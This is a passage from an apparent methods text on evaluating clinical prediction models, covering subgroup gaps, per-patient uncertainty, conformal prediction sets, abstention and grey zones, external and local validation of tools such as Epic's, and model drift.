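When subgroups are small, large gaps in measured performance can arise by chance. If a model finds 8 of 10 sick patients in a subgroup, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 49% to 94%. Even with 50 sick patients in each of five groups and a true sensitivity of 80% in all of them, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities will differ by about 13 points on average. Yang and colleagues report a 100-point gap between age groups in the rate of missed cases for one finding with 163 images. That gap probably comes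 from a few people in one age group.

As with repeated sepsis scores, confidence intervals should come from resampling patients rather than single images. The resamples do not count as extra patients. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁶ for a difference measured on 666 images, which is smaller than their type of test can produce from that many images. They probably ran the test on the 1,000 resamples instead of the images.

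When many subgroups are compared, some differences will look significant by chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the Holm-Bonferroni correction to account for this. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19 and so on, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The correction makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect, so a gap that is not significant should not count as evidence that the model is safe for that group. Their framework therefore allows a result of "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail.

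### Searching for unlabelled subgroups

A list of subgroups made in advance will miss some failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures do not always match the patient traits that developers have on record. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for the missed failures.

Experts can write a fuller list of disease subtypes and label the test images by subtype, but this is slow and finds only problems in the subtypes they thought to list. Another way is to read through the model's errors and look for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. The person reading the errors may still overlook a dangerous subtype that appears only two or three times.

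Software can also cluster the images by the network's internal representation of them, and a person then examines the clusters with the most errors. Among the pneumothorax images, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method found little in a set of bone X-rays. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), one reason the method can fail is that training makes networks insensitive to variations such as how an image was acquired, so the representation may contain little information about them.

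Every method for finding weak subgroups looks for groups of patients on whom the model did badly, and some of those poor results will be due to chance. Researchers need to test the model on new patients from the subgroup to find out how large the weakness is.

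## Estimating and communicating uncertainty about a single patient

A model can do well in every subgroup and still give one patient an unreliable risk estimate. Yusufujiang and colleagues built five models from the same data to detect blood clots in the leg. Their study illustrates the difference between three things people often confuse when they ask how sure a model is.

The confidence interval around an AUC shows how precisely a study estimated the AUC, not how uncertain the model's prediction is for a single patient. In one study, an ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.84, with a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.85, so another sample from the same population would probably give a similar figure. The interval is narrow because the study had 6,087 patients. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC and its interval unchanged, because the AUC depends only on how the model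 ranks patients.

The regression gave patient 1142 a 36% chance of having a clot. Even if that figure is right, the doctor does not know whether this patient has one. Statisticians call this uncertainty about the patient aleatoric, and a larger study would not remove it.

The estimated risk may also be wrong. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gave the same patient a risk of 3%, and a neural network gave 37%. Doubt about the estimate itself, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from limited data and from choices the developers made, and the AUC does not measure it.

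### Similar AUCs, different risks for the same patient

The five models used the same six predictors: age, sex, cancer, an earlier clot, a blood test called D-dimer, and whether another diagnosis was at least as likely. Doctors use a risk of 2% as the threshold for further tests. For patient 195, the random forest gave a risk of 0%, logistic regression 1.1%, the neural network 1.2%, ridge regression (which pulls the coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting) 2.8%, and the support vector machine 10%. Doctors using either of the last two models would have sent this patient for further tests. For patient 1142, the risks differed by up to 34 percentage points, but all were above 2%, so the decision would have been the same.

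Across all the patients, the 2% threshold gave very different results.

| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 98% | 31% |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 82% | 75% |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 81% | 81% |

Three models have an AUC of 0.84. Of the 1,146 patients with a clot, one model misses about 23, another misses about 206, and ridge regression misses none because it flags every patient. Some of this difference is due to ordinary miscalibration.

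Yusufujiang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison with QRISK3, the heart risk score. For people whose QRISK3 risk was about 10%, the level at which NICE tells doctors to offer a statin, a random forest predicted risks between 2.9% and 9.2%, and a neural network predicted risks between 2.4% and 7.2%.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much models can disagree about the same patient's risk. They combined 33 ways of building a model for ovarian cancer, 6 ways of defining the measurements or handling missing data, and 3 hospitals as the source of the training patients, which gave 594 combinations. They trained a model for each combination on each of 100 random samples, 59,400 models in total, and used every model to estimate the risk for the same 100 women. They then repeated this with larger training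 samples, drawn from synthetic data that imitated the real patients.

| | 400 training patients | 10,000 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe: average spread of one woman's risk | 22 points | 4 points |
| Same recipe: models that disagree with the majority decision | 6% | 1% |
| All recipes: average spread of one woman's risk | 46 points | 39 points |
| All recipes: models that disagree with the majority decision | 12% | 11% |

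The spread is the range that holds the middle 95% of the models' estimates. The decision is whether to operate at a 10% risk. The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 throughout. More data almost removed the differences between models built by the same recipe, but barely reduced the differences between recipes or between hospitals.

These figures probably overstate the uncertainty about a model that has passed a proper evaluation. Some of the 59,400 models had AUCs as low as 0.79, and some would have led to worse decisions than using no model, so an evaluation would have rejected them. But Barreñada and colleagues never varied the six predictors, and they think they underestimated the uncertainty overall.

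A patient's risk depends on which predictors are used because each patient belongs to many groups at once. A woman's risk among women of her age differs from her risk among women with tumours of the same size, and neither is her one true risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Barreñada and colleagues argue that a benefit to the population is enough to justify a model, even though it may recommend treating a patient when an equally useful model does not. Net benefit supports this because it depends on how many patients with and without the disease a model flags, not on which ones. Doctors should still tell a patient whose risk is near the treatment threshold that another good model might have put them on the other side of it.

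### Measuring the uncertainty of a risk

*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2025) recommends that developers report the uncertainty of each predicted risk. Few tools do this, but the CRASH calculator for head injuries does. It estimates that a hypothetical 54-year-old has a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 48% to 69%.

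The most general way to get an interval for one patient's risk is the bootstrap, which is also used to correct an AUC for overfitting. As for that correction, developers rebuild the model on resampled data, but they record the patient's risk from each version. After 1,000 or more rounds, they take the range that holds the middle 95% of the risks.

Riley and colleagues did this 10,000 times for two models of death after a heart attack, one built on 40,830 patients and the other on 500 of them. The model built on 500 patients estimated one patient's risk of death at 24%, with an interval of about 8% to 58%. A doctor could not tell from that estimate whether the patient's risk was fairly low or very high.

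Refitting is too slow for many neural networks. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, review the alternatives.

| Method | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Regression formula | Calculates the interval from the uncertainty of the coefficients | Almost nothing, but it ignores how developers selected the predictors |
| Bootstrap | Rebuilds the model on many resampled datasets | The full building process each time |
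| Ensemble | Trains several networks on the same data and compares their risks | Training and running every network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Switches off random parts of one network and repeats the prediction | Many runs per patient, but no extra networks to train |
| Bayesian neural network | Replaces single weights with ranges of plausible weights | Approximations, because an exact calculation is infeasible; a popular one gives ranges that are too narrow |
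| Gaussian process | Measures how similar the patient is to those in the training data | Computation that grows steeply with the number of patients |

Most of these methods hold the recipe and the data source fixed. In the ovarian cancer experiment with 10,000 training patients, a bootstrap interval would have been about 4 points wide on average, while predictions from models across all the recipes and hospitals spanned 39 points. A narrow interval therefore shows only that the developers had enough data for the model they chose.

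A hospital that buys a model usually cannot calculate even this interval, because it receives only one formula or a web page. Riley and colleagues want developers to release the bootstrap models too. Until developers do, evaluators can use the confidence band around the calibration curve. In the external test of the breast cancer recurrence model, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk between 25% and 45%. The band describes everyone with the same predicted risk, whatever their age or tumour, so it is less specific to the patient than a bootstrap interval. But it can show that the predicted risk is wrong, as it does here, whereas a bootstrap interval would be centred on the wrong risk.

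### Whether a wide interval should change the decision

One objection is that a decision needs only the best estimate of the risk. At a decision threshold *t*, treating a patient with risk *p* is worth (*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*) in units of true positives. This value is linear in *p*, so its average depends only on the average risk. Treating a patient whose risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15% is worth the same, on average, as treating one whose risk is certainly 10%.

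Riley and colleagues point out that the best estimate of a patient's risk can depend on the uncertainty around it. In their example, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The regression equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but the average of his bootstrap risks is 4.7%, which changes the decision. This is seldom important, since the two choices are almost equally good for someone so close to the threshold.

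Uncertainty about a patient's risk helps doctors decide whether to look for more information. Suppose doctors treat at a 10% risk, and patients A and B each have a best estimate of 8%. A's risk is equally likely to be 7% or 9%. B's has a two-thirds chance of being 2% and a one-third chance of being 20%. For now, doctors should treat neither. Learning A's exact risk would not change that decision, but B's might turn out to be 20%, and treating B would then have a net benefit of 0.10/0.90, or 0.11 true positives. Since this happens a third of the time, better information about 1,000 patients like B is worth about 37 true positives. The same reasoning is behind the agreement that uncertainty about net benefit matters when deciding whether to do more research.

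Another test can still be useful when the interval is narrow. The interval applies to the risk given the predictors already in the model, and a scan could divide patients like A into some with a very low risk and others with a high one.

Riley and colleagues do not want doctors to give every patient an interval. A man with a 0.5% risk of prostate cancer and an interval of 0.1% to 10% might ignore the upper end if he is 85 and has several other illnesses, while a healthy man of 40 with the same estimate might ask for more tests. A member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, remembered a consultant quoting a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure was. The member called it "ethically mandatory" to tell patients that predictions are uncertain, but accepted that some would rather not know. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids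 advises caution in communicating uncertainty, because it can be distressing and hard to understand.

### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty as a list of diagnoses instead of an interval. A prediction set is a list of possible diagnoses built to contain the true one with a stated frequency, such as 90%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain the common version, split conformal prediction, which works with any model and requires no retraining. It needs a calibration set, meaning patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. With 99 such patients and a 90% target, it goes as follows:

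1. For each calibration patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. The score is high if the model made the true diagnosis look unlikely.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9 × (99 + 1), which is the 90th. (If the result is not a whole number, round up.)
3. Suppose the 90th score is 0.70. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%.

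If the model gives a new patient an 85% probability of one diagnosis and 15% of another, the prediction set contains only the first. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, it contains both. If four diagnoses each have a probability of 25%, it is empty.

The 90% comes from the rank of the new patient's score. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. For 90 of the 100 ranks, it is no higher than the 90th calibration score, so the true diagnosis is on the list. This works even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists.

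The 90%, which researchers call coverage, is an average over patients and possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration patients, the coverage a hospital gets could easily range from about 83% to 95%. Hullman and colleagues complain that some applied papers call the prediction sets "personalized", although nothing guarantees 90% coverage for a particular patient.

Like overall sensitivity, coverage can be high on average and much lower in a subgroup. In a population where 5% are sick, a method that lists only "healthy" for every patient has 95% coverage and misses every sick patient. Developers can calibrate separately for each diagnosis or subgroup, but by the formula in step 2, each group then needs at least 9 patients for a 90% target and at least 99 for a 99% target. With fewer, the set has to list every possible diagnosis.

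Rare, severe errors are the hardest to rule out. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a conformal method that limits severe errors in the action taken, tested on three kinds of medical image. The method could support a 5% limit for COVID-19 and skin lesions, but not a 1% limit for any of the three, because there were too few severe cases to support one even with no errors. Supporting a single 1% limit at the usual 95% confidence requires about 300 severe cases without an error.

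The guarantee fails when the patients change, because the new patient's score is then no longer equally likely to fall at each rank among the calibration scores. If a new scanner causes the model to give true diagnoses lower probabilities, more than 10% of patients will have scores above 0.70. Some methods reweight the calibration patients or keep adjusting the cut-off, but they need information about how the patients have changed or a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses.

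Even when coverage holds, it is not obvious how a doctor should use a set. Hullman and colleagues note that a set does not show which of its diagnoses is more likely. Probabilities of 55% and 45% produce the same set as 69% and 31%. A set can also leave out a diagnosis that should change what the doctor does. In the example, this happens if the 15% diagnosis is cancer and doctors act on a 10% risk. Sets suit a decision maker who wants to make the worst case as good as possible, but a doctor with calibrated probabilities can weigh the harms directly.

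Developers often report how many wrong predictions the sets would have "rescued" by including the right answer. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of cancer classification, found that the set contained the right answer for 79.7% of misclassified patients. In one breast cancer case, the set listed three subtypes, which the researchers read as a prompt for further tissue tests. But a high rescue rate follows almost automatically from a high coverage target. If a model's top diagnosis is right 60% of the time and its sets reach 90% coverage, the sets must rescue about 30 of every 40 errors. The size of the sets is a better guide to their usefulness, because a set that listed every subtype would rescue every error.

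### Models that can abstain

A model abstains when it gives no answer and passes the case to a clinician. Kompa and colleagues argue that medical models need this ability because a doctor with an unusual case would ask a colleague. They found that four of the most cited medical machine learning models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* made the same complaint: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

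Kompa and colleagues describe two patients with average predicted heart disease risks of 55% and 65%. The standard deviation of the predictions across 1,000 bootstrap models was 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. They would seek more information on the patient with the larger standard deviation, though the paper contradicts itself about which patient that is. They also expect that letting a model abstain would protect patients unlike those in the training data, such as someone whose organs are mirrored.

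Evaluating a model that abstains requires both the share of cases it answers and its error rate on those cases. Researchers also call the share answered "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of prediction sets. Plotting the error rate against the share answered gives a risk-coverage curve, which some studies, such as *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, summarise by the area under it.

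In the 1,000-patient example, suppose the model answers only when the risk is below 2% or at least 30%.

| | Answers everyone, 10% threshold | Answers only below 2% or from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 100% | 62% |
| Error rate among answered cases | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| Sick patients flagged | 40 | 25 |
| Sick patients missed | 10 | 2 |
| Sick patients passed to a clinician | 0 | 23 |

Abstaining cuts the model's error rate by two thirds, mostly because the cases it still answers are easy, including 570 healthy people with a risk below 2%. Clinicians get the 384 patients it abstains on, 23 of whom are sick, and the benefit of abstaining depends on how well they find those 23.

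*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* shows the same pattern in images of the digestive tract. In a test where the image resolution had changed, the model's accuracy was 68% when it answered every case and 85% when it answered only the 25% it was most certain about. For that 25%, specificity reached 98.5%, but sensitivity rose only from 46% to 61%, so the model still missed 39% of the abnormal cases among them. When the researchers split the images at random instead, the most certain 25% contained no errors. The model's certainty was therefore less reliable after the images changed, which is when Kompa and colleagues most want it as a safeguard.

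Which cases the model abstains on also matters. The speech study measured certainty by the model's highest output probability, so on a yes-or-no question the model abstains when the predicted risk is near 50%. But if doctors act at a 10% risk, the decision is easy for a patient at 50% and difficult for one near 10%.

Kompa and colleagues describe an alternative that gives abstention its own penalty. Suppose the penalty is 9 for a missed case, 1 for a false alarm and 0.3 for a clinician's review. For a patient with risk *p*, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for flagging and 9*p* for not flagging. The model should leave patients below 3.3% unflagged, flag those above 70% and refer everyone in between to a clinician. If the penalty for a review is 0.9 or more, the model should never abstain, because even at a 10% risk, where the choice is hardest, the average penalty for flagging or not flagging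 is only 0.9. This calculation assumes that the review is always correct.

### Rule-in, rule-out and grey zones

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, propose that the hospital set a minimum PPV for automatically ruling a disease in and a minimum NPV for automatically ruling it out. The method then finds the lowest cut-off above which the PPV meets its target and the highest cut-off below which the NPV does. Patients whose scores fall between the two cut-offs are in the grey zone, and a clinician must review them.

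Kim and colleagues applied this to two mammography systems cleared by the US regulator, using 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them with cancer. The first system had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. With the targets set at 100%, the second system ruled out cancer in 290 women and the first in 167. At targets below 95%, the first system had the smaller grey zone. A hospital that wanted to take the safest mammograms off its radiologists' lists might therefore prefer the system with the lower AUC.

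This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues set the cut-offs and counted the women in each zone on the same 1,000 mammograms. With a 100% target, the rule-out cut-off is the score of the lowest-scoring cancer, so a single unusual cancer can decide the comparison. The rule-out zone contains no cancers only because of how they defined it. If future patients are like those in the study, then by the rank argument from conformal prediction, the next cancer has a 1 in 401 chance of scoring below all 400 in the sample and falling in the rule-out zone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that cut-offs at such high targets can be unstable, and call for larger studies at several centres.

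Predictive values also depend on prevalence, which was 40% here. Where 1% of women have cancer, calling every woman healthy gives an NPV of 99%, so a 99% target would put everyone in the rule-out zone. NPV is also an average over the whole zone, so women just below the cut-off have a higher risk than the zone's average. A hospital could avoid both problems by calculating the risk near the cut-off in its own patients.

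Kim and colleagues summarise the grey zone by multiplying the share of healthy patients above the rule-out cut-off by the share of sick patients below the rule-in cut-off. For the 1,000 patients, with cut-offs at 2% and 30%, the product is 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.20. The share of patients in the zone, 38%, is easier to use for planning staffing.

Neither number predicts how well radiologists will read the remaining mammograms. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) found that projections were wrong when they assumed the software's and radiologists' scores were unrelated. The same cancers tend to be difficult for both, so the radiologists' usual sensitivity and specificity are a poor guide to their performance in the grey zone.

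### What clinicians do when they see the uncertainty

Clinicians ask for this information. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a doctor wanted "not just a score but some idea of how confident the system is". It is less clear whether having it improves their decisions, and the experiments are mostly small.

The most encouraging result comes from *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, which randomised 31 pharmacists (30 finished) to check filled prescriptions using AI advice with or without its uncertainty shown. Those who saw the uncertainty generally decided faster, and it protected them when the AI wrongly advised approving a misfilled medication. Without it, the advice slowed them down, and bad advice made them less accurate. Checking a prescription has a definite right answer, so the result may not carry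 over to decisions about risk.

Other studies did not measure whether decisions improved. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of outlines that software had drawn on MRI scans. When they also saw the software's uncertainty, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are improvements only if the trust was warranted, and neither measure shows whether the physicians caught more errors.

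*Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* compared physicians' estimates of the risk of a bloodstream infection before and after they saw a model's prediction. The physicians' sensitivity rose and their specificity did not change. For 18 infected patients, physicians first estimated a very low risk, then raised it after seeing the prediction. But because the study compared using the AI only with using no AI, it cannot separate the effect of showing the uncertainty from the effect of showing the prediction.

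Trying to improve doctors' judgement about when to trust AI has not clearly worked either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a quasi-experiment with 20 physicians in Japan. The ten in the intervention group got 41.5% of diagnoses right and the ten in the control group 46%, a difference that was not significant. Physicians in the intervention group judged correctly whether to trust the software in 61.5% of cases. They got 54% of diagnoses right in those cases and 21% in the others. That gap does not prove that judging trust correctly improves diagnosis, since both are more likely in easy cases.

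*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a larger test of abstention. It assigned 259 clinicians to work without AI, with all of its predictions, or with AI that withheld some potentially harmful ones. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from clinicians' over-reliance on AI overall, but it increased false negatives, possibly because some clinicians took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. The experiment probably overstated the benefit of abstention, because the researchers used the true diagnoses, with some deliberate errors added, to decide which predictions to withhold. Software in a clinic would have to decide without knowing the diagnosis.

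## Testing a model where it will be used, and after it is in use

Before a hospital uses a model, it needs to know how the model performs on its own patients, because results from elsewhere can be a poor guide. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts death from COVID-19 and was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect anything from 0.63 to 0.87. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E) could fall anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict four times as many deaths as occur in one hospital and only half as many in another.

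### Why results differ between hospitals

Patients differ between hospitals even when the hospitals apply the same entry rules. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Every model in the study had a higher AUC at the cancer centres.

Equipment and procedures also differ between hospitals. A neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on factors such as age, pain and recent falls, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and the urgency of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. The network had apparently learned which scanners and orders went with fractures, and another hospital may use its scanners differently.

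Clinicians also record the same thing in different ways. Among 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20%, depending on who had examined them. Some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others, and clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model built on rough measurements can do worse when it receives more precise ones.

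### Separating a uniform patient mix from a worse model

A model's AUC falls when patients are more alike, as the section on the AUC explained. If the model's risks are correct, they determine the AUC it should have in any group of patients, so we can calculate how much of a fall this similarity explains. Suppose that in hospital 1 half the patients have a 10% risk and half have 50%, while in hospital 2 half have 20% and half have 40%. The prevalence is 30% in both. With correct risks, the model's AUC is 0.74 in hospital 1 and 0.62 in hospital 2.

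If hospital 2 measures an AUC of 0.62, the model is ranking patients as well as it should. If it measures 0.55, the model is ranking them worse than it should, perhaps because an input means something different at that hospital.

Van Calster and colleagues report a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUC was 0.76 on the patients used to build the models and 0.64 on new patients. The new patients came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit people who resemble each other. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the 0.64 to 0.68, so the greater similarity among the new patients explained about a third of the drop.

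### Epic's tools across hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of the prediction tools that Epic supplies with its medical records software. The studies covered more than 2.3 million patients.

| Tool | Results pooled | Pooled AUC | Lowest and highest | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
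| Deterioration on the ward | 15 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 7 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Death within a year | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

The shortfall for readmission is less serious than it looks, because three of the seven results come from unusual groups: patients receiving antibiotics at home, cancer patients, and patients at a Swiss hospital. The other four cover general admissions at US hospitals and range from 0.71 to 0.76, which matches Epic's figure.

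The sepsis shortfall is harder to explain away, since none of the 11 results reaches the bottom of Epic's range. But the pooled figure depends on which scores each study counted. Patel and colleagues took 0.62 from Kamran and colleagues, one of the four AUCs in that study.

For a hospital, the spread of results matters more than the average. The pooled sepsis AUC has a 95% interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but five of the 11 results fall outside it because it is an interval for the average, not for individual hospitals. A rough calculation from the 11 results suggests that a new hospital should expect an AUC between about 0.50 and 0.80. Nine of the results come from a single hospital network, where the two hospitals with the most sepsis (12% of patients) had the lowest AUCs, 0.54 and 0.56.

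The same threshold can also perform differently in another group of patients. At a threshold of 45, the tool that predicts death within a year had a sensitivity of 63%, a specificity of 70% and a PPV of 38% in patients with metastatic cancer. Among people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern United States, the same threshold had a sensitivity of 23%, a specificity of 98% and a PPV of 22%.

Patel and colleagues could not pool calibration results because most of the studies did not report them. They also note that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, in which case the true averages are even lower.

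### A kidney model that failed every useful test

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease, using a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. All five had an AUC of 1.00 on the 61 patients held back for testing. Eniolade then applied the models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 23 of whom had the disease, and scored the models against eight pass marks set before the analysis.

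| Check | Pass mark | Result in Boston, five models |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | At least 0.85 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | At most 0.10 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Change in ECE since the first test | At most 0.05 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| Coverage of 90% prediction sets | At least 90% | 21% to 25% |
| Change in coverage since the first test | At most 5 points | 57 to 76 points |
| Sets that name exactly one diagnosis | At least 70% | 47% to 100% |
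| Largest gap in ECE between subgroups | Under 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Code is public | Yes | Yes |

A pass earned two points and a near miss earned one. The models scored 2 to 4 out of 16, all for published code and for naming a single diagnosis. Naming a single diagnosis is of little use when it is wrong for three quarters of the patients.

An ECE of 0.76 in a group where 24% are ill implies that the model gave almost everyone a risk near 100%. Eniolade considers the lower prevalence in Boston the most direct cause. But the models had separated sick from healthy Indian patients almost perfectly, and a change in prevalence alone would leave such a model nearly right. The inputs are a more likely cause. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian patients. The Boston diagnoses were also calculated from creatinine, a blood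 measurement that the models used as an input, so a model that used its inputs properly should have ranked these patients far better than chance.

The study therefore provides little evidence about how well kidney models work in new settings in general, and Eniolade presents it as a stress test, not an estimate of clinical performance. The sample was also small, with 23 sick and 74 healthy patients, so the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.50 runs from about 0.36 to 0.64. The subgroup check compared only two age groups, of 55 and 42 people, because the groups with diabetes and high blood pressure had fewer than ten patients each.

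Fixing pass marks in advance stops a developer from lowering them later, but these marks are debatable. The AUC target is as arbitrary as the usual cut-offs, and QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.77 and good calibration, would have missed it. Because the points are added together, a model can make up for wrong risk estimates with points for public code. None of the marks concerns net benefit.

### One external validation or many local ones

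Van Calster and colleagues agree with Collins and colleagues that no model is ever truly validated. They want researchers to build fewer models and to test promising ones in many places.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that every hospital test a model before using it and repeat the test regularly. They argue that researchers tend to choose external datasets because the data are available, not because they resemble the patients the model will serve. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a popular research database that recruited only people aged 40 to 69. Youssef and colleagues add that many models rely on inputs that reflect how a hospital works, so they would question how a model for predicting readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

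Others want to keep external validation. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool used outside the setting where it was developed, but agrees that it must be repeated. A hospital choosing among five products cannot install all of them, so results from other hospitals help it decide which one to try. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review in which almost a quarter of deep learning studies lost more than 0.10 on the performance scale when tested on outside data, so even one external test can rule out weak products.

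Many hospitals cannot test models locally. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, described by the University of Minnesota, about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to run these checks. Epic has released free software that automates part of the testing, according to This Week Health's *Empowering individual health systems to validate AI models*.

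Even with the right software, a small hospital may have too few patients to tune a model quickly. Suppose it admits 3,000 people a year and 5% develop sepsis. Those 150 cases a year are enough for a basic check within months. But Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for tuning version 2 of its sepsis model to local patients, which would take this hospital more than 11 years of admissions. Pooling records with similar hospitals nearby would be quicker, but the pooled result could hide a problem at one of them.

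### How to run a local check

1. **Run the model on past records.** Check first that the hospital records every input, in the same units and with the same meaning. The kidney models would have failed here, before anyone calculated an AUC.
2. **Run it silently.** The model scores current patients, but clinicians do not see the scores. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends this step for checking data and workflow without affecting care. It can reveal problems that old records conceal, such as a laboratory result that reaches the system hours after the model needed it.
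3. **Wait for enough events.** Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 guidance papers and found a common rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without, or 200 of each. With 100 events, the 95% interval around an O:E ratio of 1 runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, and with 200 from about 0.87 to 1.15.
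4. **Score it.** This means calibration, the AUC compared with the one expected for these patients, the PPV at the intended threshold, and net benefit compared with current practice, with the main subgroups checked separately.
5. **Recalibrate, rebuild or reject.** A model that ranks patients well but gives wrong risks is a candidate for recalibration. For example, a thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* kept an AUC near 0.90 at a second hospital but predicted about 60% more events than occurred, with a calibration slope of 0.30. If the ranking is poor, developers can re-estimate the effects of the inputs or add new ones, but a hospital that bought a closed product usually cannot. If the model still does not beat current practice on net benefit after recalibration, the hospital should reject it.

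### How models drift

A model that passes initial testing can still become less accurate later. EuroSCORE predicts death after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. It predicted a death rate of 5.6% in 2001, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% in 2011, when the actual rate was 2.8%. Over that period its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

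*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a model of severe tooth loss from 2016 to 2024. The model's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) fell from 1.01 to 0.79, meaning that by the end it predicted more cases than occurred.

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2016 and 2017 visits to an emergency department in Western Australia to predict which patients would be admitted, so that managers could plan beds. They then ran it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Without updates, its average AUC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the training period. But its expected calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and its forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every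 six months cut the average forecast error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better (4.5). Errors still grew over time, possibly because each retraining used all the old data and so gave recent changes little weight. They tried only these two intervals, so yearly retraining might have done nearly as well.

A model's performance does not always decline quickly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.85 in 2018 patients, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. But that test did not measure calibration.

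### What to monitor, and how often

Hospitals can monitor a model's inputs, its predicted risks and the patients' outcomes. Inputs and risks are available at once. Williams and colleagues tracked inputs with the population stability index, which compares the share of patients in each category with the share in the training data:

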